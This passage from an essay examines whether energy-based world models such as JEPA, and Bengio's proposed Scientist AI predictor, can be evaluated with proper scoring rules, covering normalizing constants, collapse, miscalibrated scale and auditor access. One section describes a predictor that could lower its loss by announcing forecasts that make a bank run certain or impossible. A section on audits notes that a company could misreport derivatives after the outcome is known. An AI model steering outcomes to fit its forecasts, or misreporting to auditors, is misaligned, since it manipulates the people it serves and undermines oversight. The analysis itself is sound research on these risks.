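An estimated log score is useful for comparing forecasters when the error in ln Z is clearly smaller than the difference between their scores. With the base-rate start, the two larger models in the table differ by about 38 nats, while the two estimates for each model differ by less than 1, so the ranking is secure. With the uniform start, the second model's loss could be between about 107 and 151, so it can't be ranked against a model with a loss of 120.

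For forecasts with separated regimes, a log score computed from even a rough estimate of ln Z can be more informative than the Hyvärinen score. Reversing the odds of failure worsens the log score by 0.83 nats but barely changes the Hyvärinen score, so an error of 0.2 nats in the estimated difference between the two forecasts' ln Z would not hide the mistake.

But an estimate of Z that misses a regime can be worse than no estimate. If the sampler finds only the normal regime, it estimates Z as 0.8 for the correct forecast and 0.2 for the reversed one. The reversed forecast then appears better by 0.55 nats, while the two would nearly tie under the Hyvärinen score. If the evaluator can't show that the sampler reaches every regime, the Hyvärinen score is safer for comparing the regimes' centres and spreads. Neither score is reliable for comparing the odds between regimes in that case.

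## Whether an unnormalized world model can be held to a forecasting standard

In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) defines a world model as a causal model that takes an observation and an intervention and predicts the outcome. A robot can use one to compare possible actions before it moves.

### Two research programmes

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system called Scientist AI, whose Predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The Predictor is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior and a fixed dataset. They call a predictor honest if its answers are calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they would use the Predictor as a guardrail that blocks actions whose predicted risk of harm is too high.

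Yann LeCun, of AMI Labs, advises researchers to "abandon probabilistic model in favor of energy-based models". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says producing a distribution over all possible video frames is "mathematically intractable". His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a predictor forecasts the representation of the next observation. The prediction error serves as the energy.

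The normalizing constant is a small problem for a single Scientist AI query, because a statement is either true or false and two probabilities are easy to normalize. It is a large problem for a model of video. The rules that avoid the constant suggest an argument that such a model can still meet a forecasting standard:

1. The evaluator records outcomes in a space fixed before the forecast.
2. The energy means minus the log density, up to an added constant.
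3. Under a strictly proper rule, the honest forecast has the lowest expected loss.
4. A good score justifies using the forecast for decisions about particular events.
5. An outsider can check the score.

If all five conditions hold, a homogeneous rule such as the Hyvärinen score, or a sample-based rule such as the energy score, could replace the log score.

### The space of outcomes

A JEPA model learns the space in which it predicts. LeCun acknowledges that the main danger is what he calls collapse, where the encoder ignores its input and always outputs the same thing, making prediction trivial. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this. Suppose one number in the representation follows N(0, 1) and the forecaster honestly reports that distribution. Further training then multiplies the number by a, and the forecaster honestly reports N(0, a²).

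| Multiplier a | Expected log score | Expected Hyvärinen score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | −0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | −0.88 | −50 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | −3.19 | −5,000 | 0.0056 |

Every loss improves, although the forecaster has learned nothing more about the world. Honesty is optimal for any given a, but here the forecaster also controls a.

Researchers have several ways to prevent collapse. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) analyses a training loss that adds the squared prediction error to the average squared dot product between the prediction and the representation of an unrelated outcome. If all representations have length one, a constant encoder has no prediction error, but its second term is 1. An encoder that spreads outcomes evenly over k perpendicular directions, with perfect predictions, has a total loss of 1/k. LeCun's lecture describes another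 method, SIGReg, which pushes the representations towards a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction.

These methods fix the scale, but the encoder still determines which features to keep. An encoder for driving videos could keep the weather and the road surface, which hardly change from one second to the next, and leave out pedestrians. Its forecasts would score well under any rule. LeCun considers the ability to ignore unpredictable details an advantage of JEPA, and it may well be useful for planning. But it makes forecasters hard to compare, because each is scored only on the features its own encoder keeps.

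*Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) measures how much of a model's apparent forecasting ability comes from features that persist. Each model saw a clip of household video, then used its own training criterion to rank eleven candidates from the same video and pick the true continuation. Shrinking the representation can't help, because it doesn't change the ranking, but a model can often succeed by picking the candidate most like the clip it just saw. On the same 27,000 trials, the predictor added 29 percentage points to the accuracy of V-JEPA 2.1, a JEPA model for video, but only 3 to 4 points to that of V-JEPA 2. It reduced the accuracy of two action-conditioned models, though Maheshwari tested these outside the conditions they had trained for.

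An evaluator can meet the objection by fixing one encoder for everyone. *Generative World Modelling for Humanoids* (2025) describes one such contest, the compression track of the 1X World Model Challenge. A fixed program converts robot video into tokens from a finite list, and entrants forecast the next three grids of 32 by 32 tokens. The loss is the cross-entropy computed from each token's 500 highest-ranked values, which is close to a log score. This truncated loss is proper only if the rule also treats tokens outside the 500 correctly. Adding up the losses for all 3,072 tokens gives the joint log score only if each forecast takes the preceding tokens into account.

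When a world model predicts tokens, normalizing each forecast takes only a short sum, so the evaluator no longer needs a rule that avoids the constant. However, the score covers only what the tokens record. The world model in *Planning in 8 Tokens* (2026) represents each moment with at most 16 tokens to make planning fast. A low log loss on those tokens would not show how well the model predicts details that the encoder dropped, and it would not be comparable with the log loss of a model that uses hundreds of tokens per moment.

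### Energies that only rank

LeCun describes the energy as a "contrast function" that is low near the data and higher elsewhere. E and 2E meet this requirement equally well but give different forecasts. For example, doubling the correct energy for N(0, 1) halves the forecast variance and raises the Hyvärinen divergence from 0 to 0.5.

The same calculation works for any distribution that meets the boundary conditions. Let J be the average squared length of the true log-density gradient. Multiplying the correct energy by t gives an expected Hyvärinen score of

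(½t² − t) J.

When a correct energy is multiplied by t, its score is −½J at t = 1, the best possible value, and 0 at t = 2. A flat function also scores 0, so doubling a correct energy removes its whole advantage over a forecast with no information.

The Hyvärinen score therefore exposes a wrong scale but leaves it in place. An evaluator or developer can correct it by choosing the multiplier with the lowest average score on a separate set of outcomes:

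t = (average of ΔE) / (average of |∇E|²).

For the doubled energy x², the formula gives the correct multiplier, 2/4 or ½, without needing the normalizing constant. But a single multiplier can't correct an energy that is too steep in some contexts and too shallow in others, or one that has the wrong shape. For example, x⁴ ranks outcomes exactly as x² does, but no multiple of it is the energy of a normal distribution.

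The forecast implied by JEPA's squared prediction error depends on how the error is interpreted. If it is minus the log density of the next representation, the forecast is a normal distribution with variance ½ in every coordinate, no matter how uncertain the future is. Interpreting it as minus the log density of the next video frame makes even less sense. If representations have length one, the squared distance between two of them is at most 4, so no frame can be more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as any other. Meaningless frames vastly outnumber realistic ones, so they would receive nearly all the probability.

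*VJEPA* (2026) observes that earlier JEPA-based planners use a deterministic training loss and provide no probabilistic model. It proposes a version of JEPA that learns an explicit predictive distribution, which a scoring rule could evaluate.

Common evaluation measures don't detect a wrong scale. *MA-WAM* (2026), which presents a world model for multi-agent planning, reports calibration as the correlation between predicted and realized returns, after standardizing both. The median rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.85 in the three groups of tasks. Doubling every prediction would leave these figures unchanged. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates successes from failures. In its experiments, recalibrating the probabilities could change a proper score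 substantially while hardly affecting the ranking measures.

A world model's predicted standard deviations can be far too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduces a world model for robots that predicts a standard deviation along with each future state. In four long test runs, the average error was between ten and ten thousand times the average predicted standard deviation, depending on the model. The original method discards these standard deviations, so they did not harm its results, but they would score very badly as forecasts. Even at a ratio of ten, the excess log loss would be about 75 nats per predicted quantity, assuming normally distributed errors and a constant predicted standard deviation.

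### Honest forecasts and trained networks

Strict propriety identifies the best forecast among all possible forecasts. A network can represent only some of them, and training may not find the best of those. The one-parameter rain model described earlier reached the lowest log loss available to it and was still miscalibrated.

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose exact minimum is the posterior. Their accuracy claims are asymptotic in data and computation, and they leave corrections for finite samples and finite computation outside the paper's scope. In practice, they would allow for error by using conservative margins and having the system decline to answer when it is too uncertain.

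The third premise matters more for training than for grading. An evaluator can score a network's forecasts without assuming that the network has converged. If training stopped too early, the average loss on new outcomes will tend to be higher, unless the resulting error barely affects the score.

The score compares forecasts with what happened, but Scientist AI aims to match the posterior given a particular prior and dataset, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge can be mistaken. A predictor that reproduced this posterior perfectly would be honest in their sense but could still score badly. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a predictor is dishonest or misinformed.

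Propriety also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank equals whatever probability the forecaster announces. Every announcement q is then accurate, and its expected Brier loss is q(1 − q). This is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and zero for a forecast of 0% or 100%, so the forecaster does best by making the run impossible or certain. Bengio and colleagues try to remove this incentive from training by having the Predictor learn from a fixed dataset, so that the consequences of releasing its predictions never feed back into the same training run. An evaluator can take a similar precaution by keeping forecasts secret until the outcomes are known.

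### Decisions about particular events

The fourth premise is the weakest for the rules that avoid the normalizing constant. A model may have a small Hyvärinen divergence from the true distribution and still give a badly wrong probability of machine failure. A small energy-score divergence mainly limits the average error across thresholds.

Forecasts of rare harms are difficult to evaluate with any scoring rule. The guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues compares the predicted log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains, and blocks the action if the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm and the forecast is 1 in 100,000. The log-odds are off by 4.6, which could easily change whether the guardrail blocks the action. Yet the error raises the expected log loss by only 0.0036 nats and the expected Brier loss by about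 one millionth.

LeCun's planner handles safety by adding guardrail costs to the states it predicts and searching for actions with a low total cost. If the model predicts a single state, the total cost can fail to reflect the risk. Suppose a pedestrian will stay on the pavement with probability 95% and step two metres into the road with probability 5%. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error puts the pedestrian 0.1 metres into the road, where the guardrail cost might be low. LeCun's designs allow for a variable that selects among possible futures, which would let the planner consider both cases, but it would also need their probabilities to weigh them against each other.

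One remedy is to score the relevant event directly. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, does this in its random worlds alongside a general forecast score. A submitted model's CRPS or energy score may exceed a reference by at most 0.04, and its Brier score for a first-passage event (a quantity reaching a given level) by at most 0.03. The event limit is still fairly loose, since a Brier excess of 0.03 allows a typical error of 17 percentage points in the event's probability. Raghu and colleagues similarly score AI agents that work in many steps. The agent states its probability of eventual success after every step, and they score the whole sequence with a weighted sum of proper scores. Reporting the true probability at each step is the unique optimum.

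A model that scores well under one way of choosing actions may score poorly under another. Suppose a driving model forecasts gentle braking correctly, but its forecasts for sharp swerves have an excess log loss of 1 nat. If swerves make up 1% of the recorded actions, the average excess is 0.01 nats. A planner that relies on the model might choose swerves because the model wrongly predicts that they will go well, and the model's average excess could then approach 1 nat.

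*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) addresses this problem for prediction sets, which are regions meant to contain the next state with a stated probability. It reweights past cases by how much more or less often the new policy would choose each action. Errors in estimating these weights reduce the guaranteed coverage, and reweighting cannot help with actions missing from the record.

### What an auditor needs

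The fifth premise depends on how much access the auditor has.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen score | First and second derivatives of the energy at each outcome | Outcomes must be continuous and the energy smooth |
| Pseudolikelihood, ratio matching | The energy at each outcome and its neighbours | Outcomes must be discrete |
| Energy score, CRPS | Independent draws from each forecast | A Markov chain may stop too early |
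| Brier score for an event | The event's forecast probability | An unnormalized model doesn't supply it directly |
| Log score | A normalized density, or an estimate of ln Z | Errors in ln Z change the score |
| Calibration test of Glaser and colleagues | Gradients at the outcomes and at reference points | It can miss wrong odds between regimes |

A company that offers a model only through an online interface may let outsiders draw samples but not differentiate the energy. They can still use the energy score, which needs only samples. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting animal movements, uses the energy score partly for this reason. If the interface returns energy values, outsiders can also approximate the Hyvärinen score by evaluating the energy at the observed outcome and a small step in each direction along every axis, which takes 2d + 1 evaluations for d quantities.

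The auditor shouldn't let the company report the derivatives itself after the outcome is known, because the company could lower its loss without limit by claiming a very sharp curvature at the outcome. The company has to commit to an energy function beforehand, for instance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model. For the same reason, it has to hand over any samples before the outcome occurs.

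An auditor can also estimate event probabilities from samples, but only roughly when the event is rare. If the model gives an event a 1 in 10,000 chance, 1,000 independent draws will contain no instance of it about 90% of the time. The auditor then can't distinguish this forecast from one that rules the event out.

Scientist AI would also assess latent statements, such as scientific hypotheses, whose truth nobody may ever observe, so some of its forecasts cannot be checked against outcomes. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a test that needs no outcomes, based on the law of total probability. Suppose a predictor gives a hypothesis a 50% chance, and gives an event an 80% chance if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false. It should then give the event a 50% chance overall, so a direct answer of 30% would be inconsistent. The Predictor's training penalizes such inconsistencies, and the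 paper examines whether current language models avoid them without that training. A predictor could pass this test and still give incorrect probabilities.

### How researchers evaluate world models

Researchers have begun to grade video world models with proper rules. *Dynamical State-Space Diffusion for Spatiotemporal Prediction* (2026) generates 100 videos for each forecast and computes the energy score over the complete videos, the CRPS for individual pixels, and a variogram score for changes over time. It also reports conventional measures such as PSNR, which compares each generated video with the real one frame by frame. Averaging such a measure over separate videos isn't proper, for the same reason that averaging the errors of individual simulation runs isn't.

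*DriveOddsBench* (2026) grades driving models with the fair CRPS and the energy score, computed from physical quantities measured in the generated videos. These quantities define the outcome space, but some videos don't yield valid measurements. The benchmark keeps a set of measurements only if all 17 are valid, so it evaluates the model's forecast conditional on validity. If measurements failed mostly in videos of collisions, for example, the scores would largely exclude the predicted collisions. The models also receive no information about the car's future actions, so the benchmark doesn't test predictions about interventions, which are central to LeCun's definition of a world model.

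Other benchmarks use situations in which the evaluator knows the true distribution. *PAWBench* (2026) specifies a starting image, an action and a finite list of outcomes before testing any model, and derives the correct probabilities from features such as symmetry or the sizes of sectors. If a quarter of a wheel is red, a spin should end on red in a quarter of the generated videos. The evaluator can then estimate the model's divergence from the true distribution, whereas an ordinary average score also includes an unknown entropy. But using few videos exaggerates the error. A perfect model of a fair coin would appear to be off by 12 percentage points on average if the evaluator generated only ten tosses.

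*CaliBench* (2026) also compares generated videos with known distributions. It finds that leading models concentrate too much probability on a few outcomes, and often produce only one, even when each video looks realistic. Models that came close to the right distribution when two outcomes were equally likely did much worse when there were many outcomes or the odds were very unequal. The benchmark covers only final outcomes, not whole trajectories.

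In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) present C³, a system that generates a video of what a robot will do and attaches a confidence to each small part of it. They train a separate network with a proper scoring rule, either the Brier score or cross-entropy, to estimate the probability that each generated part lies within a set distance of the real one, measured in the representation of a pretrained encoder.

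The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 7 percentage points on test videos from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and 10 points on 50 recordings with unfamiliar objects, lighting or backgrounds. A constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy would have no gap, so these figures don't show that the confidences are informative. Mei and colleagues found that parts with higher confidence tended to have smaller errors, but the correlations were modest, at −0.37 or weaker. Their proof of calibration assumes that training reaches an optimal solution, and they say the guarantee holds only within the training distribution.

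Calibrated confidence of this kind doesn't imply a correct distribution over futures. Suppose a cup is equally likely to fall to the left or to the right, and the model always generates a fall to the left. A confidence of 50% in the relevant parts of the video is then perfectly calibrated, even though the generated futures give a fall to the right zero probability. The Brier loss of the confidences also can't rank video models, because a model whose videos are always wrong would get a perfect loss by assigning zero confidence everywhere.

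No one appears to have used a proper scoring rule to evaluate the predictive distribution of an energy-based world model from 2025 or 2026. In his lecture, LeCun cites success in planning and signs of intuitive physics, and Maheshwari's test measures ranking accuracy.

That test could be made proper with little extra work. With eleven candidates, normalizing exp(−E) takes a sum of eleven terms, and the log loss of the resulting probabilities can be compared with ln 11, or 2.40 nats, the loss from giving every candidate equal probability. Doubling the energy would change this loss but not the accuracy. The evaluator would have to account for how the wrong candidates were chosen, because the correct probability of each candidate is proportional to its density under the forecast divided by its density under the distribution the wrong candidates were drawn from. The score would also measure only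 how well the model tells the real continuation from those alternatives, which is a much weaker test than forecasting the probability of a collision.
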